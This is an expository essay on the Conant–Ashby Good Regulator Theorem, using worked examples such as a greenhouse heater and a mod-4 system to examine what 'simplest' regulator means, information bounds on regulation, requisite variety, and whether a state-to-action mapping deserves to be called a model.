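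One could try to improve the theorem by replacing its standard with one of these measures, but the conclusion may then fail. Consider a greenhouse with two windows, each open half the time, independently of the other. The system state is the number of open windows, which is zero with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/2 and two with probability 1/4. The heater has a low and a high setting:

| Heater setting | No window open | One window open | Both windows open |
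|---|---|---|---|
| Low | right temperature | right temperature | too cold |
| High | too hot | right temperature | right temperature |

An optimal regulator always produces the right temperature, which is the only outcome available in all three states. It must set the heater to low when no window is open and high when both are. When one window is open, either setting works. A deterministic regulator always uses the same setting in that state, so its setting carries 0.81 bits of information about the number of open windows. A regulator that tosses a fair coin when one window is open is just as successful, but its setting carries only 0.5 bits.

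If "simplest" meant "carrying the least information about the state", the coin-tosser would be simpler than both deterministic regulators, and the theorem would be false for the greenhouse. It would also be false if "simplest" meant "using the fewest distinct actions", because all three regulators use two settings, so the coin-tosser would be among the simplest.

Description length is another candidate, and perhaps the closest to what people mean by a simple rule. Ruffini measures regulation by the algorithmic complexity of the controlled output, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Applied to the regulator's rule instead, this measure would favour (r1, r2, r2), which can be written as "r1 in s1, otherwise r2", over (r1, r3, r2), which needs an entry for each state. It would usually count against regulators that toss a coin too, since their descriptions have to mention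 the coin. For rules this short, though, which one counts as simplest depends heavily on the language used to describe them.

Description length can also rank rules differently from the other measures. The wire that copies a dial's 360 positions to a pointer uses 360 actions and reveals the dial's position exactly, yet "copy the reading" describes it completely. A rule that assigns one of two actions to each position without any pattern reveals at most one bit about the position, but takes about 360 bits to write down. Both rules are mappings, so the 1970 standard treats them alike.

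### Reading the disturbance instead of the state

So far the regulator has received the state itself. In the arrangement that Conant and Ashby describe first, it observes the disturbance D instead. The mapping σ gives the state that each disturbance causes, S = σ(D), and ρ gives the regulator's action. Because two different disturbances can cause the same state, the word "simplest" now excludes some deterministic regulators as well.

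To see this in the running example, let four disturbances produce the three states. Two of them, d2 and d2′, both cause s2. The last two columns give two deterministic rules for a regulator that can tell all four disturbances apart:

| Disturbance | Probability | State it causes | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1/2 | s1 | r1 | r1 |
| d2 | 1/8 | s2 | r2 | r2 |
| d2′ | 1/8 | s2 | r2 | r3 |
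| d3 | 1/4 | s3 | r2 | r2 |

Both rules always produce outcome a, so both are optimal. Rule B gives a fixed response to each disturbance, with no randomness. But the 1970 proof describes a regulator only by p(R|S), its response probabilities in each state. In s2, rule B takes r2 half the time and r3 half the time, because d2 and d2′ are equally likely. So p(r2|s2) and p(r3|s2) are both 1/2, exactly as for the regulator that tosses a fair coin in s2, and the two regulators have the same description in the proof.

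The last step of the proof therefore removes rule B along with the coin-tosser. It picks either r2 or r3 for s2 and uses that action whenever s2 occurs, whichever disturbance caused it. Any rule that remains has the form

ρ = h∘σ,

which means that one can get the action by first applying σ, to find the state, and then applying h. This is the equation ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) that the paper gives as its definition of a model, with the disturbance as the common input. A regulator of this form responds to disturbances only through the states they cause.

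The simple version of the triviality objection fails here, because a deterministic regulator no longer has to be a model. Four disturbances and three actions allow 3⁴ = 81 deterministic rules, and only the 27 that treat d2 and d2′ alike have the form h∘σ. Of the other 54, 52 are poor regulators. For example, changing rule A to take r1 on d2′ produces outcome b one time in eight, giving an entropy of 0.54 bits. The remaining two are rule B and its mirror image, which takes r3 on d2 and r2 on d2′. Both are optimal, so they are ruled out only by the requirement that the regulator be the "simplest".

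This form comes partly from the lemma. Under an optimal regulator, d2 and d2′ must lead to the same outcome, since otherwise switching both to the action with the likelier outcome would lower the entropy. If only one action produced that outcome, the regulator would have to take it on both disturbances, and ρ = h∘σ would follow from optimality alone. The word "simplest" is needed only because r2 and r3 both produce that outcome.

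The equation shows why Conant and Ashby are right to call modelling "stronger" when the regulator reads the disturbance. If the regulator reads S, its input is already the state, so σ is the identity function and ρ = h∘σ becomes ρ = h. Any deterministic regulator satisfies this, with its own rule as h. A regulator that reads D also satisfies the equation automatically if every disturbance causes a different state, because the state then identifies the disturbance. So modelling is stronger only when some disturbances cause the same state. Even then the condition is weak, since the constant regulator satisfies it.

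Wentworth makes the same change in his first repair of the theorem. He gives the regulator an input X instead of the state S and assumes that X determines S. He says the 1970 proof still works, and he thinks Conant and Ashby probably meant this version. The conclusion is that the regulator's action must be a function of S even though the regulator never receives S, and a deterministic regulator could fail to meet that condition.

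But his reading of "simplest" as "contains no unnecessary noise" is too narrow for this version. Rule B contains no noise, but its action is not a function of S. For the result to hold, "simplest" must also rule out responding differently to inputs that pose the same problem. Wentworth adopts this standard when he turns to expected utility, and says that such differences in response are unnecessary complexity in exactly Conant and Ashby's sense.

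The change is easier to see in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which first defines unnecessary complexity as unnecessary randomness. That is enough to show that the regulator is a function of its input. The paper then extends the definition to include a deterministic regulator that takes different actions, with the same result, on two inputs that imply the same thing about the system. With this broader definition, it shows that the regulator takes the same action on any two such inputs.

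The wider standard is probably the right reading of the 1970 proof, because that is what having only zeros and ones in p(R|S) means when the regulator reads D. It is also somewhat intuitive, since Rule B seems to waste effort by distinguishing d2 from d2′ for no benefit.

But a regulator that ignores the difference between two disturbances is not always the simpler device. Suppose the disturbance in the greenhouse is the positions of its two windows, and a switch on the left window sets the heater to high when that window is open and low when it is closed. The heater is then on low if both windows are closed and on high if both are open. If only one is open, either setting works. The temperature is always correct, although the heater has no connection to the right window.

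This regulator does not have the form h∘σ. The state is the number of open windows, but when only one is open, the heater runs high if it is the left window and low if it is the right. A regulator of that form would have to run high only when both windows are open, or whenever at least one is. Either version needs a second switch and some way to combine the two signals. By the 1970 standard, the two-switch heaters are simplest and the one-switch heater is unnecessarily complex, though most engineers would say the reverse.

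The greenhouse is a made-up case, but such a case needs only a tie and a disturbance that is easier to sense in part than as a whole. The one-switch heater may model the left window, but the theorem guarantees a model of the system, whose state in this example is the number of open windows.

### Counting only the actions' effects

A comment on Wentworth's post relays a proposal that might seem to make "simplest" unnecessary. It considers only the "consequential parts" of the regulator's action, meaning the information in the action that affects the outcome. Suppose the action affects the outcome only through a function I₁(R), and the state only through a function I₂(S). The proposal is that for every good regulator, I₁(R) is a function of I₂(S). If two actions differ only in ways that never affect the outcome, I₁ has the same value for both, so choosing between them by coin toss doesn't change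 I₁(R).

This works for actions that are interchangeable in every state. We can add an action r5 to the running example that has the same outcome as r2 in every state, like pulling the same lever with the other hand. A regulator that switches at random between r2 and r5 fails the 1970 standard, but I₁ treats the two as one action, so the randomness disappears without any appeal to simplicity.

The tie between r2 and r3 is different because these actions have the same effect only in s2. In s1, r2 gives b and r3 gives c, and in s3, r2 gives a and r3 gives c. I₁ depends on the action alone, so it can't merge r2 and r3 without losing a difference that affects the outcome in s1 and s3. If I₁ keeps them apart, the regulator that flips a coin between them in s2 still has a random consequential part. That regulator is optimal, so the proposal is false for "every good regulator". The argument given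 for the proposal assumes that the regulator is "simplest" with respect to I₁, so it still relies on that word.

Letting the merging depend on the state, so that r2 and r3 count as one action in s2 and as two elsewhere, would only restate the lemma. The consequential part of an action in a given state would then be the outcome it produces there, which is a function of the state for every optimal regulator, even when actions tie. This doesn't determine which of the tied actions the regulator takes.

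## What survives: the states a good regulator must tell apart

The critics are right that having a mapping from states to actions means little, because bad regulators have one too. But a defender of Conant and Ashby can reply that very few of these mappings are optimal. In the running example, only 2 of the 27 are. What those two have in common depends on the outcome table, so we may learn something about the system from it.

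### Distinctions that the outcome table forces

The argument is simplest when a regulator can hold the outcome constant. Suppose there is exactly one outcome that the regulator can produce in every state, as a is in the running example, and call it the target. For each state s, let A(s) be the set of actions that produce the target in that state. An optimal regulator has zero outcome entropy, so it always produces the target. It therefore takes only actions from A(s) in state s.

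Suppose two states, s and s′, both occur with positive probability, and A(s) and A(s′) share no action. An optimal regulator must then act differently in the two states, so it needs some input, such as a sensor reading, that differs between them.

In the running example, the sets are A(s1) = {r1}, A(s2) = {r2, r3} and A(s3) = {r2}. A(s1) has no response in common with the other two sets, so every optimal regulator must tell s1 apart from s2 and s3. A(s2) and A(s3) share r2, so an optimal regulator may merge s2 and s3, as (r1, r2, r2) does, but it doesn't have to.

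This holds for every optimal regulator, not only the simplest. A regulator that tosses a coin between r2 and r3 in s2 still never takes r1 there, so it separates s1 from the other states as reliably as a deterministic one. Since s1 has probability 1/2, knowing whether it has occurred gives exactly one bit of information, and every optimal regulator's action must carry at least one bit about the state. The actions of the three optimal regulators compared earlier carry 1.00, 1.16 and 1.50 bits.

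The condition also excludes many deterministic regulators, whereas "R is a function of S" excludes none. Of the 27 mappings, it excludes the 15 that take the same action in s1 as in s2 or s3, including all three constant regulators. The other 12 make the required distinctions, but 10 of them are still not optimal because they take an action outside A(s) in at least one state s. For example, (r2, r1, r1) separates s1 from s2 and s3 but produces b, b and c.

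Unlike the 1970 definition, this condition depends on the system being regulated. If r2 also gave a in s1, it would produce the target in every state. The condition would then correctly require no distinctions, because a regulator that always took r2 would be optimal without sensing the state.

In the greenhouse, either heater setting works when one window is open, so a regulator may treat "one open" like "none open" or like "both open". It must still tell "none open" from "both open". A regulator can therefore group the states in more than one way, as long as it keeps certain pairs apart.

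Even that list can be incomplete. Suppose that actions x and y work in one state, y and z in a second, and x and z in a third. Any two of these states share a working action, but no action works in all three, so an optimal regulator must use at least two actions across them. In general, the minimum number of distinct actions an optimal regulator can use is the size of the smallest set that contains at least one action from every A(s).

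Sometimes a regulator can achieve any of several outcomes in every state. The pointer that follows the 360-position dial, for example, can keep any fixed gap from it. A regulator with zero outcome entropy must pick one of these outcomes as its target, and A(s) depends on which one it picks. All optimal regulators must make a distinction between states only if every possible target requires it. In the dial example, every target requires telling all the states apart, because keeping a fixed gap takes a different pointer position at each dial position. The wire from dial to pointer therefore has to transmit all 360 positions, even though it may be a poor model of whatever turns the dial.

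### How much information regulation takes

The same idea has a version that covers imperfect regulators. It uses mutual information, the quantity that earlier tables listed as the information an action carries about the state:

I(R;S) = H(S) − H(S|R).

Here H(S|R) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once an observer knows the action. If the action reveals the state completely, I(R;S) equals H(S), and if it reveals nothing, I(R;S) is zero.

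Suppose that each action, taken on its own, sends different states to different outcomes. Once the action is known, the outcome is then just a relabelling of the state, so H(Z|R) = H(S|R). Learning the action cannot raise the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Z) is at least H(Z|R). Together these give

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(S|R) = H(S) − I(R;S).

So the regulator can remove at most one bit of variation from the outcome for each bit of information its action carries about the state. This limit holds for any regulator, good or bad, whether or not it randomizes.

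A system with four equally likely states, numbered 0 to 3, shows the bound at work. The actions also run from 0 to 3, and the outcome is the sum of the two numbers, less 4 if the sum reaches 4 or more. In symbols, ψ = r + s mod 4. Each action shifts every state by the same amount, so it never merges two states and the condition is met. The states have 2 bits of entropy. In the table below, each regulator is a list of its actions in states 0, 1, 2 and 3:

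| Regulator | I(R;S), in bits | Lowest H(Z) the bound allows | Actual H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 2, 3) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 3, 2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A constant regulator leaves all 2 bits of variation in the outcome. A regulator restricted to actions 0 and 2 can carry at most 1 bit about the state, so at least 1 bit remains in the outcome. The regulator (0, 0, 2, 2) reaches this limit by producing only outcomes 0 and 1. Removing all the variation takes four actions, and (0, 3, 2, 1) does this by cancelling each state exactly.

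The table also shows that a regulator can carry information about the state and still regulate badly. The regulator (0, 2, 0, 2) carries one bit about the state but removes no uncertainty from the outcome, because it takes the same action in the wrong pairs of states. The regulator (0, 1, 2, 3) copies the state and still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, since doubling the state gives only outcomes 0 and 2. All 256 deterministic regulators for this system are models by the 1970 definition. Only 24 of them take a different action in each state, as perfect regulation here requires, and only 4 of those hold the outcome constant.

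The bound fails without its condition. In the running example, the action r2 produces a in both s2 and s3, so it removes the variation between them without any information about which one occurred. The regulator (r1, r2, r2) carries 1 bit of information about a state with 1.5 bits of entropy. The bound would therefore leave at least half a bit of entropy in the outcome, but the outcome entropy is zero.

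### Requisite variety

This bound is close to a law in Ashby's 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Ashby called the number of distinguishable elements in a set its variety, and sometimes used the logarithm of that number instead. He described regulation as a game in which one player picks a disturbance and the regulator replies. Many such games are too easy to be interesting, so he assumed that no reply gives the same outcome for two different disturbances.

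Ashby's law of requisite variety then follows by counting. With four disturbances and two replies, the regulator must use one of its replies for at least two disturbances, and those two lead to different outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety". The information bound requires the same condition on the outcome table, but it also takes into account how often each possibility occurs.

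Popular statements of the law tend to drop this condition. According to *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, reacting in the same way to two different disturbances would give two different outcomes, so complete regulation needs at least as many counteractions as disturbances. The running example shows otherwise: (r1, r2, r2) handles three states perfectly with two actions. The entry does allow for passive protection such as insulation, which it calls buffering. With variety measured in logarithms, its full formula is

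V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where V(E) is the variety of the outcomes that matter, V(D) that of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's actions, and K is the reduction due to buffering. One could count the merging that r2 does as part of K, but then K is no longer a fixed property of the system's surroundings, because it depends on the action.

Requisite variety has also been called trivial. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls it "a limited tautology" rather than a general law, and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may lead designers to overlook effective controllers. By contrast, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a page of notes on his work, describes it as a very simple theorem with profound consequences. These judgements are compatible. The law follows by arithmetic from Ashby's assumption about the outcome table, but whether a real system fits that assumption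 is an empirical question. A designer who doesn't check may add sensors and actions that the system doesn't need.

Having enough actions also doesn't guarantee choosing the right one. Heylighen's *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* covers this with a separate principle. A regulator without knowledge has to choose blindly, which is less likely to work the more kinds of disturbance there are. In the mod 4 system, a random action hits a given target one time in four. Heylighen treats the Conant–Ashby theorem as an equivalent principle, but the theorem is weaker, because it also holds for systems in which one blind action always works.

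Conant had already been working on the quantitative question. *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) describes regulation as closely tied to the "transinformation", an older name for mutual information, between the regulator and the system it opposes. In 1970, Conant and Ashby cited this work as the reason to suspect that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation. Their title sounds less odd in this context, because a regulator that must share information with its system does reflect the system to a measurable degree. But the 1970 theorem contains no measure of shared information, and its proof places no condition on ψ from which one could derive a minimum.

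### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

A later theorem replaces the condition on the outcome table with a correction term. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that observe a system before acting with controllers that act blindly. Engineers call the first kind closed-loop and the second open-loop. In the notation used here, their result is

H(S) − H(Z) ≤ M + I(R;S).

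The left side is the reduction in entropy the regulator achieves. M is the largest reduction any blind regulator could achieve with the same outcome table, under any distribution of states. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one bit of reduction beyond M.

A later paper by the same authors, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a short proof. Consider only the occasions on which the regulator takes some action r. The states on those occasions have their own distribution, p(S|r). A blind regulator that faced this distribution and always took r would produce the same outcomes, so the reduction on these occasions can't exceed M. Averaging over all the actions gives

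H(S|R) − H(Z|R) ≤ M.

The theorem follows because H(Z) is at least H(Z|R), and H(S|R) equals H(S) − I(R;S). If no action merges states, a blind regulator can't reduce entropy, so M is zero and the theorem becomes the earlier bound.

Touchette and Lloyd's main illustration is a two-state version of the mod 4 system. The state is 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. Neither action merges the states, so a blind controller cannot reduce uncertainty about the state, while one with a perfect sensor can always bring the state to 0. If the two states are equally likely and the sensor is wrong 10 percent of the time, its reading carries 0.53 bits of information about the state, and the controller removes the same amount from the original 1 bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is always wrong is as useful as a perfect one, because the controller then always brings the state to 1.

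In the running example M is 1 bit. A blind regulator reaches it by always taking r2 when only s2 and s3 occur and they are equally likely. The theorem therefore requires at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits of information for perfect regulation. This bound is correct but weak, since the regulator must distinguish s1 from the other states, which already requires a full bit. If we add r4, which gives a in every state, M rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the theorem correctly no longer requires any information.

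*Proof Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how loose the bound can be and how an observer might tighten it. A computer picks a string of five bits at random, and a player enters a string. If the strings match, the output is 00000, and otherwise it is the computer's string. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the output's entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. M is 1 bit in this game, so an observer who knows only the two entropies can infer that the player has at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually has 4.

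Suppose the observer tests the same player only on strings that end in 1. The player is right every time and reduces 4 bits of entropy to zero, which shows at least 3 bits of information. If a wrong guess instead produced a random string other than 00000, M would be zero and the same test would show all 4 bits. An environment where blind actions can't reduce entropy is therefore better for finding out how much information a regulator has.

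The harsher game also shows why M has to cover every distribution of states. Suppose the computer chooses between just two strings, with equal probability. A player who sees the string removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind player is wrong half the time, and the random outputs raise the entropy to about 3.48 bits, a "reduction" of −2.48. If M were the best blind result for this distribution alone, the theorem would limit the sighted player's reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that player achieves a reduction of 1 bit. M is actually zero, because when only one string is possible, a blind player can always match it and keep the entropy at zero.

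Touchette and Lloyd also tested their bound on a chaotic system, in which small differences between states grow at every step, whichever action the controller takes. The controller therefore needs information merely to keep the entropy from rising. They simulated about 10,000 runs at each of four target points, with a controller that made small adjustments whenever the state came near the target. The theory implied that the controller could not confine the state to a range narrower than the sensor's resolution times a factor of about 1.2 to 1.7, depending on the target. All the simulated controllers stayed above this limit. Those whose sensors rounded the state to a grid came close to it, while those whose sensors added random noise did clearly worse.

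The result doesn't seem to depend on using entropy to measure success. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to more general convex cost functions.

All these results rely on something about the outcome table that the 1970 theorem does not assume. Forced distinctions need states with no successful action in common. The simple information bound and requisite variety need actions that produce different outcomes in different states. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem holds for any table, but it gives a positive minimum only when the regulator outperforms every blind one. None of these results requires the Conant–Ashby theorem for its proof, so they support the idea behind that theorem's title more than they support the theorem itself.

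### When the best mapping depends on how often states occur

As the altered version of the running example showed, the best mapping can also depend on the probabilities of the states. A simpler case puts numbers on this. Suppose that the regulator can produce either a or b in s1, only a in s2, and only b in s3. No outcome is available in all three states, so some variation has to remain. The only real choice is what to do in s1:

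| p(s1), p(s2), p(s3) | H(Z) if s1 gives a | H(Z) if s1 gives b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

With the first set of probabilities, choosing a in s1 raises the total probability of outcome a to 0.8, while choosing b splits the outcomes 0.4 to 0.6. Swapping the probabilities of s2 and s3 reverses the choice. Outcome a is better in s1 whenever s2 is more common than s3. An observer who knew the outcome table and saw an optimal regulator produce a in s1 could infer that s2 was at least as common as s3, even without seeing either state.

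The optimal mapping can depend on the distribution p(S). The proof works for any p(S), but it shows only that each distribution has some optimal mapping, not that they all share one. The distribution doesn't matter when zero entropy is reachable, because a regulator that always produces the outcome a will do so however often each state occurs. In the running example, the same two mappings are therefore optimal for every distribution in which all three states occur.

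This is a further reply to the objection that any mapping will do, but it depends partly on using entropy to measure how good the regulation is. If each outcome had a fixed penalty instead, the best action in s1 would not depend on how common s2 and s3 are.

### Where the knowledge comes from

An optimal mapping therefore fits the outcome table and sometimes the probabilities of the states. It is less clear that the regulator knows any of this. An engineer might study the whole table, work out that (r1, r2, r2) is optimal, and build a device with those three responses wired in. The device needs to detect whether the state is s1, but it needs no record of what r3 would have done or why r1 is the right response. It seems natural to say that the engineer had the knowledge and the device only carries out the result.

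But someone could find an optimal regulator without writing down the table, by building all 27 deterministic regulators, running each for a while, and keeping the one whose outcomes vary least. Conant and Ashby allow for such cases in their discussion, where they say that successful regulation implies that a sufficiently similar model must have been built, whether explicitly or "simply developed as the regulator was improved". The cow that warms its blood when cold air touches its skin is presumably an example, since its regulator developed through natural selection.

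Luck is harder for them to accommodate. A regulator drawn at random from the 27 is optimal with probability 2/27. If the draw succeeds, the device is identical to the engineer's, though its selection didn't depend on the outcome table. So a single regulator's performance can't show that anyone or anything modelled the system beforehand.

However, if someone keeps changing the outcome table and keeps getting regulators that suit the new one, the method of choosing them must respond to the table rather than rely on luck. In the running example, narrowing 27 equally likely candidates to the 2 optimal regulators takes log₂(27/2), or about 3.75 bits. These bits are about the table and are separate from I(R;S). Whatever chose the mapping may have supplied them only once, whereas the sensors supply information about the state each time the regulator acts.

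One way to locate this second kind of knowledge is to change the system. If r1 and r2 swap effects, the hard-wired device keeps taking (r1, r2, r2) and fails until someone redesigns it. A regulator that learns will find the new mapping itself, so it makes sense to credit the regulator with the knowledge, because the process that selects the mapping is part of it. The 1970 theorem applies equally to both devices because it concerns the finished mapping. It therefore can't settle where the knowledge behind the mapping is, or whether a well-chosen mapping counts as a model.

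The Touchette–Lloyd theorem doesn't settle this either, because it deals only with information about the state. *Proof Explained* points out that successful control also requires actions that suit the system's dynamics. It lists as an open problem whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models those dynamics.

### A smaller search

In 1970, Conant and Ashby advised looking for the best regulator only among mappings. This advice is sound for any outcome table, provided that the regulator sees the state and p(S) stays fixed.

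The results in this section reduce the search further. In the mod 4 system, the information bound rules out a perfect regulator when the sensor delivers only one bit, so the designer can stop looking for one. When some outcome is available in every state, the designer can find it by reading through the outcome table once, noting an action that produces it in each state. With 20 states and 10 actions, the table has only 200 cells, while there are 10²⁰ possible mappings. This shortcut fails when no outcome is available in every state, because the best action in one state then depends on the outcomes in the others and on how often each state occurs.

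## Whether a mapping is enough for a model

Critics and defenders mostly agree on what the 1970 proof establishes about mappings, but disagree about whether such a mapping should be called a "model". Conant and Ashby deliberately used the word broadly, and their discussion of it is longer than their proof.

### From the cathedral to the subway map

Conant and Ashby argue for a broad meaning of "model" by moving in small steps from a replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map. The steps include an aerial photograph, which keeps the proportions of the ground, and a Mercator map, which distorts them. Working models vary in the same way. Electric current flowing through a net of conducting sheets can follow the movement of underground water in Arizona accurately and in real time. But a model sailing boat doesn't behave in proportion to a full-sized one, so relating the two takes a more complicated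 rule. Conant and Ashby could find no point in either series where the examples stopped being models.

Mathematics gave them no boundary either. They start from a strict isomorphism between two relations and weaken it step by step, first allowing a different mapping on each side, then mappings that merge elements, and finally replacing "equals" with "is contained in". This brings them to a formula from earlier in their paper:

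ρ ⊂ A·φ.

Here φ gives the state that each disturbance causes, ρ gives the regulator's action, and A pairs each state with the actions that have a good outcome there. If a is the only good outcome in the running example, the actions paired with each state s form the set A(s) given earlier. The formula requires the regulator to always take an action that A pairs with the current state, which is the paper's original definition of good regulation.

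If a relation this loose counted as modelling, every good regulator would be a model by definition, and there would be nothing left to prove. Still, the formula has an advantage over Conant and Ashby's definition because it depends on the outcome table, and only 2 of the 27 deterministic regulators satisfy it.

For machines with inputs and outputs, they list several alternatives to the definition from Hartmanis and Stearns:

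- A single mapping covers input and internal state together, instead of one mapping for each.
- A "black box" version ignores internal states and requires only that corresponding inputs give corresponding outputs.
- A "decoder" version requires the second machine to take the first machine's output and return the original input.
- A looser decoder need only return an input of the same class as the original.

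The decoder differs from the other cases because it undoes what the first machine does. By this definition, a device that unscrambles telephone calls is isomorphic with the device that scrambles them. The theorem's definition, ρ(i) = h(σ(i)), is essentially the black-box version, so it does not refer to internal states.

Conant and Ashby acknowledged that, with so many definitions available, it might seem that one could assert almost anything, including the title of their paper, and make it true "simply by adjusting the definitions". They answered that one case was "sufficiently a whole to be worth special statement", and went on to the theorem.

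This is a reason to state the theorem, but it doesn't explain why its conclusion should be about models. The proof would be the same if the paper had called h a timetable. The lack of a sharp boundary between models and other mappings does little to justify the word either, because a vague term can still have clear non-examples, as a single grain of sand is clearly not a heap.

Their own examples also suggest a minimum requirement for a model, since in each one someone can learn about the original by examining the copy. The replica shows how tall the nave is compared with its width, and the subway map shows where to change trains. One can learn less from each successive example, but always something. The definition with h doesn't meet this minimum, because it accepts a constant regulator, from which one can learn nothing about the system. One could require h to distinguish at least two states,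 but the theorem would then be false for systems where one action always works.

Because the definition is so broad, readers can also assume a narrower one. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) describes good regulators as having a one-to-one, structure-preserving relationship with their systems. The theorem's proof does not establish this. The greenhouse heater described earlier has two settings for three states, so no one-to-one mapping between them exists, yet it always produces the right temperature.

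### Keys and locks

Daniel Scholten wrote two papers on the theorem. One is a 44-page primer, which *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* calls verbose but the best explanation its author could find. The other is *Every Good Key Must Be a Model of the Lock It Opens*, and the comparison in its title is probably the best argument for calling a mapping a model.

In an ordinary pin lock, the key has to lift each pin to the right height, so the depths of its cuts match the lengths of the pins. A locksmith who has only the key can work out those lengths and build a lock that it opens. The key therefore carries detailed information about the lock, although it looks nothing like the inside of the lock, contains nothing like a description and makes no predictions. It complements the lock, much as a decoder complements an encoder.

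Suppose a caretaker has a ring of keys and picks one for each lock. In the theorem's terms, the caretaker is the regulator, the lock is the state, the key is the action, and an open lock is the desired outcome. If no key opens more than one lock, the caretaker must tell all the locks apart to succeed. This requirement follows from the outcome table.

Scholten's lock-and-key comparison depends on the keys fitting their locks. By the 1970 definition, a caretaker who reliably picks the wrong key for every lock is also a model of the locks. So is a caretaker who opens every door with a crowbar and never looks at the pins. The comparison supports the idea that success reflects the structure of a system in which only the right action works, but it doesn't show that a mapping is enough for a model.

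### When mappings come cheaply

Philosophers discussed a similar difficulty before 1970. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that perception reveals the structure of the physical world, meaning the relations among its parts, but not what those parts are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that a claim about structure alone has almost no content.

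Suppose someone claims that three unknown objects stand in some relation that puts them in order, like three people in a queue. We can label the objects x, y and z in any order and define a relation as the list of pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z). This relation puts them in order, and we can write such a list for any three objects. So from the claim that *some* relation orders them, we learn only that there are three of them. To say more, Russell would have had to specify which relation he meant, which would have required knowing more than structure.

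Hilary Putnam made a similar argument about computation in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A rock is always changing slightly, so over any period it passes through a series of physical states. Suppose a simple program alternates between two states, A and B. If "A" stands for any of the states the rock is in at the first, third and fifth moments, and "B" for any of those at the second, fourth and sixth, then under this mapping the rock runs the program. The usual reply is that a real computer would also have followed the program if conditions had been different, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. David Chalmers showed in 1996 that some stricter requirements on the mapping are also too easy to satisfy, for instance by a system that contains a clock.

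Thobani adapts Chalmers's construction to models. His target is the internal model principle, which defines a model more strictly than the 1970 theorem does. The mapping has to be one-to-one, and the controller's next state has to follow from its present one. Thobani imagines waves on a beach that alternate between high and low. The first wave either throws a rock far up the beach, if it is high, or drags it down to the seabed, if it is low, and afterwards the rock stays put. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. Counting the first wave as time 0, one can group the rock's states like this:

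| Group | Rock on the beach | Rock on the seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a high wave | even times | odd times |
| Matches a low wave | odd times | even times |

The two groups correspond one-to-one to the two kinds of wave, so the rock meets the principle's definition of an internal model. Thobani objects that nothing uses this correspondence, and that no one could predict the waves from the rock without a way to identify the groups independently of the waves. The second objection is weaker for waves this simple, because anyone who could read the rock's clock would only need to check whether the time was even or odd, though that person would be supplying most of the model.

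The theorem's conclusion that *some* mapping h connects states to actions shares part of this problem, because such claims are easy to satisfy, as Newman showed. If only the sets matter, a mapping from the states onto the actions in use exists whenever there are at least as many states as such actions. The theorem requires somewhat more, because h has to match what the regulator does, which excludes regulators that randomize. But it doesn't specify which mapping h is.

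But the parallel fails for a particular regulator. Once the states and actions are defined, an interpreter cannot choose h. If a device takes r1 in s1 and r2 in the other two states, its mapping is (r1, r2, r2), and nobody can redescribe it as (r3, r1, r1). An experimenter can check this by putting the system into each state and watching the device. The mapping also covers what the device would have done in other states, such as taking r2 if the state had been s3. Unlike with the groups of rock states, an observer can tell the actions apart without looking at the system. The mapping h is therefore a real causal fact about the device, and arguments like Putnam's don't show otherwise.

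An observer has some freedom in deciding what counts as a state. Rule B, from the example with four disturbances, responds differently to two disturbances that cause the same state, so it is not a model by the 1970 definition. But it becomes one if the observer treats the two disturbances as separate states. In general, if outside conditions fix a device's actions, the device is a model of those conditions when they are described in enough detail. Virgo and colleagues go further and treat a model as part of how an observer can interpret an agent.

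### What a mapping leaves out

Two things can correspond without one being a model of the other. The philosophical literature on structural representation, meaning representation through a likeness of structure, often uses maps as its example. The marks on a town map are arranged like the places in the town, but this match is only one of the things that make it useful as a map. A walker can also use it to choose a route, study it at home before setting out, and discover that it is wrong.

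Thobani proposes that a model's variables must predict variables in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions. Whether something is a model then depends partly on who or what uses it. A comment on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes Wentworth as saying that people who make models usually reconstruct a system's variables, parameters or structure from information about them. If "making a model" means this, he writes, Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false".

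The 1970 definition leaves out change over time. Testing whether (r1, r2, r2) captures such change requires a rule for how the states follow one another. Suppose that s1 is always followed by s2 or s3, with equal probability, and that both of these are always followed by s1. The states then occur with their original frequencies of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The regulator alternates between r1 and r2, which matches a real regularity in the system. Merging s2 and s3 preserves this regularity, just as a twelve-hour dial shows the passing of time correctly even though it merges morning and afternoon hours.

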